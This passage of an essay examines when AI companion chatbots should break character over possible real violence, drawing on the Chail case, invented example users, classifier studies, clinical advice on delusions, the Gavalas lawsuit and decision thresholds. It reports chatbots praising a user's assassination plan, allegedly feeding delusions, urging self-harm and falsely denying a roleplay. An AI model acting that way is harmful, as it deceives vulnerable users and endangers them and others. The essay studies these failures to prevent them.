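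Most of this evidence was in the journal and the video, which the model had no access to. In the chat he called himself a "Sikh Sith assassin", which combines his own religion with a fictional role. That is weak evidence at best, because many players give characters some of their own traits.

### Five invented exchanges

A question asked outside the story works best when it is about a fact. Asking "Are you serious?" invites a denial, and the Binghamton and Orlando cases show that a denial is weak evidence. An innocent user is also less likely to feel accused by a factual question. The five users below are invented.

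A crime novelist talks her plots through with a roleplay companion playing a detective. She pastes in a chapter in which a nurse kills her brother-in-law in Leeds on 3 March, and asks whether readers will suspect the nurse too soon. The chapter has a real city and a date, but she is plainly asking as an author, so the companion has no reason to break character. If her requests drifted towards details that no reader would want, it could ask whether she had based the brother-in-law on anyone. Many novelists would say yes, so the companion should notice whether she then talks about the book or the real man.

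In a war game, a player tells his lieutenant that on Saturday at five they will burn the village and take no prisoners. The village, the lieutenant and the army all exist in the game, so the threat is probably fictional, even though he speaks in the first person and gives a time. Only "Saturday" could also refer to the real world, and the model can ask whether he means a day in the campaign or this weekend. If he says that his friends play on Saturdays, nothing in the message still suggests a real plan.

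The third user comes home from work and tells his companion that he is going to kill Dean, his manager, who has cut his hours again. Dean and the grievance are real, not part of a story, but the model can't tell whether "kill" means anything more than anger. It can ask, "Are you thinking about hurting Dean, or are you furious with him?" Most people would say they were furious and carry on complaining. If he repeated the threat every night, a single answer like that would no longer be enough.

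Suppose a user has spent a month playing a knight whose children a wicked steward has stolen. In another chat, he mentioned a custody dispute and his ex-wife's new partner. Tonight the knight says that what he ordered has arrived and that he will visit the steward after Thursday's hearing, and he asks the character to remember him kindly. No single line is more violent than last week's, but the story has never included hearings, and the details now fit the user's life better than the plot. A model without access to the other chat would probably miss the connection. The companion should ask, "Outside the story, do you have a hearing on Thursday?" If he does, it should ask who the steward is.

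A user stops using the character's name and says that on Friday he is going to hurt his former flatmate. He says he has been practising and knows where the man will be, and he thanks the companion for being the only one who listened. The model can infer from this message alone that the disclosure is real. It can still ask, "Is this something you are going to do on Friday?" A "yes" would confirm the disclosure, but a "no" would not rule it out, given what he has already said.

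### Chail's messages by date

The same signs can be applied to the extracts from Chail's messages that Hilliard published.

| Date in December 2021 | What was new | Innocent reading | What it justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | He says he is an assassin | A game, three days after joining | Keeping it in memory |
| 11th | A practical preparation, and an expectation of dying | The character's mission | A question outside the story, and a response to the talk of death |
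| 13th–14th | He asks whether he is delusional, and describes voices in his car radio | Worries unrelated to violence | Reading his other messages as possibly about himself |
| 17th | He names the Queen as the person he means to kill | An alternative-history plot | Treating the plan as real |
| 22nd | He asks about acting sooner | Hardly any, after the earlier messages | Treating it as urgent |
| 24th | He says he will die the next day | Hardly any | Treating it as an emergency |

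Chail's statements on 11 December met the threshold for asking a question. He said he had tried something out, which suggests he had acted outside the chat, and he was still calling himself an assassin six days after first doing so.

The user's messages crossed the threshold for a real disclosure on 17 December. By then, earlier signs pointed to his own life, although a sentence about assassinating a queen could, by itself, be the opening of a novel. His messages of 22 December also contained something close to a farewell: "We might possibly meet earlier than expected. Then we'll be together forever."

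Two other exchanges bear on whether he thought he was roleplaying. When Sarai brought up roleplay on 9 December, he asked what kind it meant. This would fit somebody who didn't think he was already in one, though a player choosing his next game might ask the same thing. On 18 December he asked how much of Sarai's love had been a lie. He had stepped out of any story by himself, so Sarai could have asked about the Queen then without interrupting one.

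This reading benefits from hindsight. The court picked out a small number of lines from 5,280 messages, or about 230 a day, and anyone who knows how the story ended will immediately see how those lines connect. Without that knowledge, what Chail wrote on 5 December gave the model reason only to remember it. The judgements about 11 and 17 December are more secure because they use only what he had typed by then. But at his average rate, about 1,400 messages separated those two dates, so the second judgement depends on the model remembering the exchange on 11 December.

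### How well classifiers separate fiction from intent

Many safety classifiers judge whether a text is harmful, not whether its writer means it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes separate labels for intent (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and content (harmful material in the conversation). It reports that earlier classifiers do not separate the two. On a companion app, a single harm label could easily flag the novelist, whose chapter is full of violent content but has no harmful intent, and pass the knight, whose last message has harmful intent but almost no violent content.

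Even classifiers that assess intent are mostly designed to detect misuse of the chatbot. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes a grader that uses the earlier conversation to rate the user's latest message as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. "Unclear" covers requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Someone who confides a violent plan may make no such request, as with Chail, who mostly wanted love and reassurance.

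It seems to help if a classifier states what it thinks the user intends. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that classifiers label harmful prompts better when their training includes the user's intent. In one format, the classifier writes out its reasoning, then the intent, then a verdict, so a reviewer could at least see why it took a message for fiction. But the verdict can still only be "harmful" or "unharmful", and a third label is needed for messages like a murder scene in a roleplay.

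Researchers who study real chat logs also have trouble telling disclosure from fiction. The codebook in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) excludes games, fiction and roleplay from the replies it counts as encouraging violence. Its example of such a reply includes the line "You should want blood." The same line could come from a revenge drama, so a coder has to use the rest of the conversation to judge whether it is fiction. Automatic flags also need checking, because only 82 of the 133 machine-flagged messages in the Stanford research expressed real violent thoughts.

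There is less evidence about long conversations. Deng and colleagues found that the timing and persistence of flagged content varied more over the week in the more distressed groups, which makes a check at any fixed point less reliable. Zhang and colleagues analysed each session's topics separately and acknowledge that this misses what develops between sessions.

Users report that characters forget the plot. One person quoted by Ma and colleagues had to write a summary every four messages because of this. A model that has lost track of the plot can't detect when a user departs from it. The posts in that study end in March 2025, and newer models handle long texts better. None of these studies tests the hard case, in which the same violent sentences appear late in a long chat, once as story and once as a plan. How often models miss disclosures or break character needlessly in such chats is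 therefore unknown.

### Whether asking chills fiction and invades privacy

Users who expect questions about real violence may stop writing dark stories or stop confiding. One Reddit user in Ma and colleagues' sample was happy to "express emotion to something that will never tell anyone else". Kieserman and colleagues found others complaining that Character.AI's filters blocked even cuddling. A question about real violence could feel like an accusation to someone who uses roleplay to work through a traumatic event.

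The objection is a decisive reason not to ask at every violent line. A user as talkative as Chail has about 115 exchanges a day, so at the rate Deng and colleagues measured, he would be interrupted about 11 times a day. The objection is much weaker if the model asks only after several signs that would each need a different innocent explanation, because most writers would never be asked. Users also already step out of their stories. Ma and colleagues quote one who tells the character mid-conversation to stop doing something, then deletes the instruction so that the story looks intact. An interruption the user didn't choose is more annoying, but the disruption is small if the model accepts a plausible answer and returns to the scene.

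The privacy worry is harder to answer, because asking whether the steward is a real person draws out a fact that the user might otherwise never have put in the log. A therapist character on Character.AI promised testers that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The company later went bankrupt and offered users' private conversations for sale, with an auction scheduled for 1 December 2026. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*).

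Asking whether a violent statement is part of the story lets an innocent user clear up the matter without anyone else reading the chat. When the signs are strong, the alternative is to send the chat to a stranger without the user's explanation. This argument for asking holds if the company deletes an innocent reply once it has settled the point and uses it for nothing else, but users have good reason to object if the company keeps every reply and can sell it later.

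## Not colluding with a delusion

Asking whether a violent plan belongs to the story only helps if the user can tell the story from the real world, and some users can't. A person in Chail's state might sincerely answer that the plan is real because an angel wants it, or because the character does. The model may then be talking to someone with a delusion, and its own earlier replies may have helped build it.

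### The clinical terms

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence, though how strongly a person believes them can vary. Hilliard found that Chail sometimes had insight into his condition even as he became psychotic.

A nurse who agrees to search a ward for a patient's imagined microphones is colluding with the delusion. The opposite mistake is confrontation, which means telling the person flatly that the belief is false and arguing until they give it up. Reality testing means checking a belief against evidence. A clinician can help someone do this, but people also do it unprompted, as when they ask a companion whether its love is only programming. The check is useless if the person rejects the answer.

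### What clinicians advise

The usual advice to staff and families is to neither collude with a delusion nor confront it. Suppose a man says that his neighbours are pumping gas through the wall and that he is going to stop them.

1. Acknowledge the feeling. "That sounds terrifying" is true whether or not there is any gas.
2. Neither affirm the belief nor attack it. The listener can ask what has been happening and how long it has gone on, but shouldn't ask how the neighbours get the gas in, because that invites him to add detail to the delusion.
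3. Say plainly, and once, that one sees it differently: "I don't think they're doing that, but I can see how frightened you are."
4. Turn to safety and sleep. What does he mean by stopping them, and does he mean tonight? Is anyone with him? When did he last sleep?

The fourth step matters most when there is a violent plan, and it doesn't require agreement about the gas. Sleep is worth raising with someone who is threatening his neighbours because, as Hilliard noted, stress and sleep deprivation can bring on psychosis. Chail was trying to email his journal at 01:52 on Christmas morning and left his hotel at 03:10.

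Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis uses a slower version of the same approach. The therapist and patient examine the belief together, consider other explanations and sometimes agree on a way to test one. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends offering this therapy to everyone with psychosis or schizophrenia.

Most advice sounds more confident than the evidence warrants. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia* (Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues, 2014) pooled the trials and found that the therapy reduced delusions and hallucinations by about 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. The reduction was only 0.08 in trials whose assessors did not know which patients had received the therapy. The trials tested months of sessions with trained therapists, so they are weak evidence of what one careful reply can do.

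There is less research on confrontation. *Confrontation vs. belief modification in persistently deluded patients* (Milton, Patwa and Hafner, 1978) compared it with a gentler way of questioning beliefs. The gentler method did somewhat better, but the study was very small. Sleep has been studied in a large trial, *The effects of improving sleep on mental health* (Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues, 2017), in which an online insomnia treatment modestly reduced paranoia and hallucinations among 3,755 students with insomnia. The trial did not study patients with psychosis, and the treatment took weeks.

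So the four steps are based mainly on clinical experience. They are still a sensible default for a chatbot, because it can follow them without saying anything false and they do little harm if the user turns out not to be deluded.

### Disagreement about entering a patient's reality

Clinicians disagree about how soon to take the third step. The psychologist Xavier Amador, in *I Am Not Sick, I Don't Need Help!* (2000), advises families to earn some trust before giving their opinion of the delusion, and ideally to wait until the person asks for it. Waiting is reasonable when the aim is to persuade someone to accept treatment over several months, but it is harder to defend when a user has said he will act on Friday.

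In dementia care, many staff go along with what the patient believes. A woman of 90 who asks when her mother is coming may grieve again each time somebody tells her that her mother is dead, so a carer might talk about the mother instead, or even say that she is on her way. Lying outright remains controversial. The argument for it depends on the patient being unable to retain the truth, so it applies less well to psychosis, where people usually remember what others told them and may recover enough to resent the lie.

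Two studies come closer to a companion's position, because in both a clinician spoke as a figure from the patient's own experience. In *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* (1964), the psychologist Milton Rokeach described bringing together three hospital patients, each of whom believed himself to be Christ. Meeting the others did not cure any of them, since each explained the other two away. Rokeach's team also sent one of the men affectionate letters in the name of a wife who existed only in his delusion, suggesting small changes to his routine. He followed some of the suggestions but still believed he was Christ. Rokeach later apologised for manipulating the men.

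The other study tested AVATAR therapy, in which a patient who hears a hostile voice talks to a face on a screen that represents it. The therapist speaks both as the face and as the therapist, and lets the face become less domineering over several sessions. *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018) compared the therapy with supportive counselling in 150 people. The voices were less severe in the AVATAR group after 12 weeks, but the difference had disappeared by 24 weeks.

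Unlike Rokeach's patient, the AVATAR patients knew who was speaking. They had agreed to the exercise, and the therapist could step out of the role at any moment. A companion that argues against violence in character is like the AVATAR therapist if the user knows the character is fictional, and like Rokeach if the user doesn't. Rokeach's letters suggest that a figure in a person's delusion can change what the person does without changing the delusion.

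### When the character is part of the delusion

A nurse can say "I don't see it that way" because she is a separate person with her own view, but a companion may itself be the subject of the delusion. If the user believes the character is an angel, they will take both its doubts and its reassurance as messages from the angel.

This is why Sarai's statement on 18 December about being a robot failed as a reality test. Chail then asked, "Was it ever real? Your love for me. It wasn't was it?" The next day Sarai told him that their love was real, and he asked her to love him for her own reasons, not because of her programming.

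Hilliard accepted that Chail had tested reality on occasions but saw force in Hafferty's view that "he did not accept the results". The chatbot also undermined the test by giving Chail the right answer and then, within a day, the one he wanted. Nobody can know whether he would have accepted the right answer if the app had kept to it, but the strength of his belief makes that doubtful. On 26 December he told hospital staff that he thought the app could be an angel, and that it and a female voice he had heard since childhood were the same person. He still reported Sarai's presence in February 2022, weeks after losing access to the app, and she disappeared only after he started antipsychotic medication.

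The robot answer also did not address the belief that mattered, which was about the angel. For a user like that, "I'm an AI" does not contradict the belief. He needed to hear that no angel was speaking, that nobody would be waiting for him after death, and that the earlier praise for his plan had been wrong.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

A lawsuit against Google describes a more extreme version of the same problem. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued in federal court in California on 4 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. The account of the conversations below comes from his complaint, which does not include full transcripts. No court had tested that account when he filed it.

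Gemini, Google's chatbot, is a general assistant rather than a companion app, and Gavalas began using it in August for things like shopping and video games. According to Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, he started talking to it by voice on 12 August. The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini draw on past conversations, and on 15 August he upgraded to a more capable model. Gemini then allegedly adopted a persona he hadn't asked for, spoke as though the two were in love, and by September was calling him its husband.

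Gavalas's alleged delusion supplied the story for his romance with Gemini. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, he came to believe that Gemini was a fully conscious superintelligence and that he had been chosen to free it from captivity. Gemini allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reports that he had no documented history of mental health problems, though he was going through a divorce.

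The complaint alleges that in late September Gemini sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which was to be its body. He went in tactical gear, armed with knives. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that the chatbot had allegedly encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy records and witnesses. The companies and places in Gemini's story were real, but no truck came. On 1 October he returned with his knives to reach a mannequin that Gemini described as its body, but he could not get in. The next day it allegedly told him that he could join it by leaving his own body, and kept encouraging him after he wrote that he was scared to die.

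According to the complaint, when Gavalas asked whether they were roleplaying, Gemini repeated his question and answered it: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No."

Google replied that the conversation was fantasy roleplay. According to the Miami Herald, the company says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "unfortunately they're not perfect".

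The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since over two months Gemini could have told Gavalas that it was an AI, given him the crisis line number and also denied that this was roleplay. Saying that it was an AI would have done little against the belief described in the complaint, because Gavalas allegedly thought that he was married to an AI. And if Google is right that the whole thing was fantasy, "No" was a false answer to the question he most needed answered, and it confirmed the story when he was testing whether it was real.

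The legal dispute is partly about whether staying in character counts as design. The complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2026), alleges that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". In May 2026 Google asked a judge to dismiss a complaint over a Florida Gemini user's suicide, apparently the same one. According to MLex's summary of the motion, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argued that the design claims are really about the chatbot's output, and that such product liability claims have consistently failed because they raise First Amendment free speech questions. The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The judge had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead, and a ruling on the motion would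 not settle what Gemini said or whether it caused the death.

### The argument from collusion

These cases suggest an argument for leaving the character once a violent plan rests on the story:

1. The user's real plan depends on something in the story, such as a captive to free or a lover to join after death.
2. When the character speaks as if that thing were real, the user takes it as confirmation.
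3. Confirmation makes the user more likely to act.
4. The model can stop confirming it without causing greater harm.

If all four hold, the model should stop speaking as the character.

The first premise fits the Gavalas complaint almost perfectly, because without a captive Gavalas had no reason to drive to the storage facility. It fits Chail only in part. He told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor, but Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen was not itself a product of mental illness. Correcting Chail's belief in the romance might have made death less attractive to him without reducing his anger about Amritsar. With a user like him, the model would also have to respond to the grievance.

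The second premise is true often enough to worry about, though users don't believe everything a character tells them. Chail accepted the declarations of love but discounted the statement about being a robot. A person with a delusion tends to accept the replies that fit it. This selectiveness weakens the premise a little, but it makes mixed messages more dangerous, because a correction doesn't undo a confirmation given in the same conversation.

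The evidence for the third is mostly opinion and allegation. Most people with delusions never attack anyone, so agreeing with a delusion does not usually lead to violence, but the premise here is that the user already has a violent plan. Brown and Blackwood, who disagreed about Chail's diagnosis, both saw the chatbot's encouragement as a possible influence on him. O'Brien describes another lawsuit, in which the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her in August 2025. The chatbot reportedly also prompted him to test whether she was a spy. A user can mistake an innocent reaction for proof when a test is based on the delusion and carried out on the person they fear, even if it resembles reality testing.

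None of this establishes how much difference the replies made. But if the model has reason to think a user's plan to kill someone is real, making the killing even slightly more likely is worse than spoiling a good deal of fiction.

### Violent users who are not deluded

Most people who threaten violence are not delusional. The man who said he would kill his manager, Dean, is angry about his hours and knows that his companion is a program. The model should not have the companion agree that Dean deserves to die, because that would encourage a killing, but it would not be colluding with a delusion. The argument from collusion also gives no reason why the character shouldn't talk the man out of the killing, because he knows who is speaking, as the AVATAR patients did.

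The objection therefore limits the argument, and a model can't remove that limit by diagnosing its users. Blackwood saw very little evidence of potential psychotic symptoms in the chat itself. Forensic psychiatrists disagreed even after interviewing Chail, so a model that has only the messages shouldn't decide who is psychotic.

It can ask the narrower question of whether the plan depends on the story being true. It can fairly ask anyone who has disclosed a plan, "Who asked you to do this?" Dean's employee would say that nobody had. A user who answers "you did" has shown that the character is part of the reason for the plan, whatever the diagnosis, and the character should then stop speaking as if the story were real. When the answer is unclear, plain speech is safer because it suits both kinds of user, unlike in-character dissuasion.

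### Abandonment and absorption

The fourth premise faces two objections about the break itself. The first is that losing the character may feel like abandonment. Chail lied to nearly everyone else, and in hospital he was distressed at the prospect of Sarai disappearing. A lonely, suicidal user whose only confidant is replaced by a warning notice may conclude that he has nothing left to lose. But this danger comes mainly from breaks that end the conversation, which the clinical advice doesn't require. A nurse who disagrees with a patient about the gas stays in the room. The model can likewise stop claiming to be a captive wife and still respond warmly, draw on what the user has said, and ask whether he is safe tonight.

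The other, harder objection is that a user may fit the break into the delusion. Somebody who believes that a company is holding his wife captive could take a sudden change of tone as proof that her captors have taken over her voice. He could also attribute a crisis line number to them, especially if it came in the same stock wording each time. This is conjecture about the kind of belief in the Gavalas complaint, not an experimental finding, but Rokeach's three patients show how readily people explain away contradictions, even face to face.

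A user's absorption in the roleplay does not make it better to collude with his delusion. If the companion, playing his "wife", says that she is safe and that he should stay at home, he might stay there for the night. If he were already on his way with a weapon, it would be hard to condemn a reply that turned him round. But he would still believe she was real, and would be ready to leave again whenever she said something that sounded like a call for help. Nobody can guarantee that the language model won't generate such a line.

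The model can avoid making it easier for the user to absorb the correction into the delusion. It should change what it claims but keep much the same manner, because an abrupt switch to official language gives the user something else to explain. It should say which parts it made up, including any mission or promise of reunion, rather than only saying "I'm an AI", which the user may already believe. It should always answer truthfully when the user sincerely asks whether this is roleplay, even if it sometimes mistakes a character's question for a sincere one and spoils the scene. The app has to carry the correction into later sessions so that the character doesn't go back to claiming that the love, the captivity or the mission was real.

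## Breaking character: forms, thresholds and wording

A model that suspects a user is planning real violence has at least five options besides playing on or replacing the character with a warning. They range from a plot change the user barely notices to ending the roleplay. Which one fits depends on how likely the intent is to be real and how much damage the response would do if the intent isn't real.

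### Five responses, from mildest to strongest

In one hypothetical case, a user plays a knight who intends to visit a wicked steward after Thursday's hearing, and the companion plays the knight's squire. Details of the user's own custody dispute have started to appear in the story.

The mildest response is to steer the plot away from the violence. For example, the squire could report that the steward has gone abroad and that the knight's daughter is ill at home. This adds nothing to a possible plan, and a user who was only playing loses one turn of the story. But it also doesn't reveal whether the user is serious, and someone with a real plan can steer the story straight back or treat the steward's absence as a delay.

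A companion can try to dissuade the user in character. If it plays a squire, for example, it might beg the user's knight not to go because he could end up in a dungeon, away from his children. This can reach a user who is attached to the squire, in language the two already share. It fails if the user treats the plea as a scene in which the hero overcomes his doubts. Even if the knight agrees to stay home, the model can't tell whether the user has changed their mind.

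The model can find that out by asking a brief question outside the story, such as whether the user has a hearing on Thursday. If the answer is innocent, the model can resume playing the squire. But the user may lie, and then a model that treats any answer as conclusive is worse off than one that remained uncertain.

In a full break with an offer of help, the model stops speaking as the squire, explains why, asks the user not to hurt the man and helps the user contact someone for help. It can now talk about what might happen on Thursday in real life. A full break is much harder on an innocent user than a question is, and a user with a real plan may feel abandoned or find a reason to dismiss it.

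The strongest response is to end the roleplay and not continue that story, or perhaps any story, so that the character can't praise the plan later. The app usually shouldn't end the conversation too, because a user who loses his only confidant can open another app within minutes, and the first company won't learn whether the danger is growing. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but directed them not to use it if the user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others.

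### The case for a full break

The argument for leaving the story altogether has three premises:

1. The character's words carry weight with the user.
2. The user may take approval inside the fiction as approval of the real plan.
3. Only a voice outside the story can speak plainly about real help.

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) defend something close to the first premise in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a cup that children use as a stethoscope when they play doctor. People who join the game can feel fear or affection without believing the story, and fiction can lower their guard against the views it presents. So a character can influence a user who isn't deluded. One woman who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend knew he wasn't real but said that "the effects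 that he has on my life are real".

This is a philosophical account supported by users' testimony. It doesn't measure how strong the influence is, but the premise requires only that there is some. The account also suggests why Character.AI's notice that everything characters say is made up offers little protection, since most users already know this and are affected by what characters say anyway.

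The second premise depends on users being able to bring their own lives into the story. Sarai called Chail's own plan wise, which an assassin in a thriller never does for a reader. Many players, though, would take praise for the knight as praise for the character only. The premise is strongest once the plot and the user's life have merged, which is also when the companion is most likely to need to break character.

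The third premise is too strong. It holds for a medieval squire, who can't explain how to reach a crisis team without breaking the fiction, and whose "seek wise counsel, my lord" could be taken as part of the plot. But a companion playing a present-day girlfriend can say "ring your sister tonight", and the user will know which sister she means, though he may not know whether her worry is part of the scene. The argument still works with the weaker premise that advice given outside the story is much harder to misunderstand.

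Some evidence also suggests that an AI can persuade people without playing a character. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Discussing the theory with a chatbot reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. The participants were calm volunteers discussing an opinion, so the finding doesn't show that an AI speaking out of character can dissuade someone with an imminent plan for violence.

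The repaired argument supports a full break when the intent is probably real, but it does not show that a break is worthwhile when the intent is unlikely to be real.

### The case for in-character dissuasion

A character who tries to dissuade the user can draw on the user's attachment to it, which could be lost if the model breaks character. Dissuasion also disrupts an innocent user's story very little, since people in stories argue about killing all the time and the user may not even notice the intervention. The best evidence for this approach is the line Chail remembered in the castle grounds, that his purpose was to live.

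In his full answer to the police, according to Hilliard, Chail gave the line as one of three reasons for changing his mind: he knew that what he was doing was wrong, he was not a killer, and he remembered what Sarai had told him. The line also did not make him careful of his own life. He approached an armed officer with the crossbow loaded and the safety catch off, and later said it had not mattered to him whether the police shot or arrested him.

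Hours earlier he had written to his sister that he didn't think a lot could have stopped him. Sarai's line may have stopped him anyway, or he may have been a poor judge of what influenced him, in which case his later explanation deserves some doubt too.

A single case can show that dissuasion is possible, but it is almost no evidence of how often it works. One success in one trial is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%. Even that range assumes a randomly chosen case, and Chail's was not. The public knows he changed his mind because he survived, was arrested and talked. A user whom a character talks out of a plan at home leaves no court record, and an attacker who ignores a character's pleas may die before reporting them. The chatbot also never fully broke character with Chail, so his case can't show whether that would have worked better than staying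 in character.

It's also unclear how much of the effect depended on the character. A model doesn't have to be Sarai to say that someone should live, though it would lack the influence Sarai had over him. After breaking character, it could keep some of that influence by repeating only the true things the character had said.

In-character dissuasion makes sense early, when the signs are weak and a question would seem odd. Once the intent is probably real, it is a poor substitute for breaking character, because a character who argues for life one day can call the killing wise six days later, as Sarai did.

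### A threshold for each response

Doctors face a similar choice when they must choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed a rule for this in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975) that also applies to companions. Let *p* be the probability that the user's intent is real, *C* the harm from acting when it isn't, and *B* the harm from failing to act when it is.

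- Expected cost of acting: (1 − p) × C
- Expected cost of not acting: p × B

Acting is better when (1 − p) × C is less than p × B, which rearranges to:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless brief break does 1 unit of harm (*C*) and a missed disclosure does 100 (*B*). The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%. A more serious step, such as ending the story for good, does more harm when the user is innocent. If *C* is 25 for that step and *B* is still 100, the threshold is 25/125, or 20%. Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so *B* = 4 and *C* = 1 also give 20%.

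In the earlier example of an app with a million users, a user flagged by the detector had about a 2.2% probability of real violent intent. That is high enough to justify a brief question but far too low to justify ending the story. A second check raised the probability to roughly 29%, which made ending the story reasonable.

The model needs a lower threshold for asking a question than for ending the story. If it ended stories at a 1% chance that the user meant what he said, about 99 of every 100 users at that level would lose their stories needlessly. If it asked no questions until the chance reached 20%, it would continue the roleplay with a user who had nearly a one in five chance of being serious.

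A question also provides information, so it is more like a medical test than a treatment. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer set two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without waiting for a result above the upper one. The man who says he has been practising and will hurt his former flatmate on Friday is above the upper threshold. A "no" from him would not lower the probability of violence enough to justify returning to the story, so the model should break character first and ask its questions afterwards.

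The 20% threshold comes from comparing the graver step with doing nothing, but a milder response may already have prevented some of the harm. If a brief break averts 60 of the 100 units of harm, the graver step can avert only the other 40, and it does 24 more units of harm than the brief break when the user is innocent. The threshold for moving from the brief break to the graver step is then 24/(40 + 24), or 37.5%.

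The weakest part of this calculation is the value assumed for B. It would be 100, for example, if a killing is as bad as a million needless interruptions, one in a thousand real disclosures leads to a killing, and a break prevents one in ten of those killings. A tenfold change in any of these guesses moves the 1% threshold to about 0.1% or 9%. The first guess is a moral judgement that weighs the annoyance of writers against the lives of people who never used the app. The other two are factual, but there is no good evidence for them.

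*C* also varies. The tenth question in a week annoys a user more than the first, and it may drive him to a service with no safeguards. The formula also assumes that acting helps when the intent is real. A clumsy break could leave a desperate user worse off, and then no probability of real intent would justify that break.

A model also can't reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance, so a company would do better to write the thresholds as descriptions of situations. OpenAI (2025) does this for another danger in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It says that a model on a live video call should say nothing when a cook walks away from a lit stove, but should speak up when dark smoke rises from the pan.

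### De-escalation and its evidence

Much of the advice on talking to someone who may become violent comes from emergency psychiatry. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, 2012), a widely used consensus statement, advises that one person should do the talking, in short sentences and simple words, and repeat the message until the patient takes it in. That person should find out what the patient wants, agree with whatever is true in the complaint, set limits without threatening, and offer a choice where there is one.

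A companion that breaks character in a chat should send a short message with one question. Chatbots tend to send several paragraphs, a list of phone numbers and an explanation of why violence is wrong. The companion also has to be specific about what it agrees with. It can agree with the employee who wants to kill Dean that losing hours without warning is hard, but not that Dean deserves it.

OpenAI also wants its models to de-escalate without moralising when a user seems open to extremism. Its model answer to someone who is thinking of joining ISIS, because the group claims to defend traditions, is more abrupt. It lists who has designated the group as terrorist, warns of the legal consequences and suggests professional support. It doesn't try to find out what the user wants, for example by asking which traditions he feels are under attack.

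The evidence for de-escalation is thin. A Cochrane review by Du and colleagues (2017) found no eligible randomised trials of de-escalation for aggression caused by psychosis. A companion review of other kinds of aggression, by Spencer, Johnson and Smith (2018), found one, on 306 people with dementia in French nursing homes. The evidence for police training is better. Engel and colleagues (2022) studied officers in Louisville, Kentucky, as the department trained them in stages, and found 28% fewer uses of force afterwards. But use of force partly measures the officers' own restraint, which has no equivalent in a chatbot because it is unarmed and not physically present.

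Kjærvik and Bushman's *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) supports the general idea of slowing things down. The review pooled 154 studies and found that calming activities, such as breathing exercises and meditation, reduced anger and aggression, while activities that raise the heart rate, such as jogging, overall did not.

All this fits the furious employee better than it fits Chail. Someone who has planned an attack for months may already be calm when he mentions it, and then trying to calm him achieves nothing. With a user like that, the model should try to delay the attack and get him in contact with another person.

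### A sample reply

The man who plans to hurt his former flatmate on Friday has thanked the companion for being the only one who listened. The model could answer:

> I'm stopping the story because it sounds like you really mean to hurt him. I'm an AI, and if anything I said in the story made this seem right, I was wrong. Please stay away from him on Friday. You told me nobody else has listened, and that sounds very lonely. Who could be with you tonight? If you feel close to doing it, call the emergency number and tell them you're afraid you'll hurt someone. We can keep talking about what happened between you and him while you try to reach somebody.

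Each sentence has a job:

- "I'm stopping the story here" marks the break and gives the reason for it. "It sounds as if" leaves him room to explain.
- The sentence about being an AI withdraws any earlier approval, which a bare statement of identity would leave standing. The withdrawal is conditional ("if anything I said") because the model may no longer have the earlier messages.
- "Please stay away from him on Friday" is a direct request about the real plan. It contains no argument for him to rebut.
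- The remark about loneliness repeats what he said himself, and it is true whatever the flatmate did.
- "Who could be with you tonight?" is the only question. It is harder to brush off than "Is there anyone?", though he may still answer that there is nobody, and then the model should help him contact a service.
- The next sentence gives him words to use, because people may not know how to report themselves as the danger. The app should fill in the right number for his country.
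- The last sentence keeps the conversation open after the story has closed. "What happened between you and him" invites the grievance without accepting his version of it.

The reply doesn't say that help is on the way or promise secrecy, since the company might not keep the conversation secret. OpenAI treats false claims that help is coming as overstepping. In its example, a user is frightened by a stranger outside, and the bad answer says the model is contacting the police.

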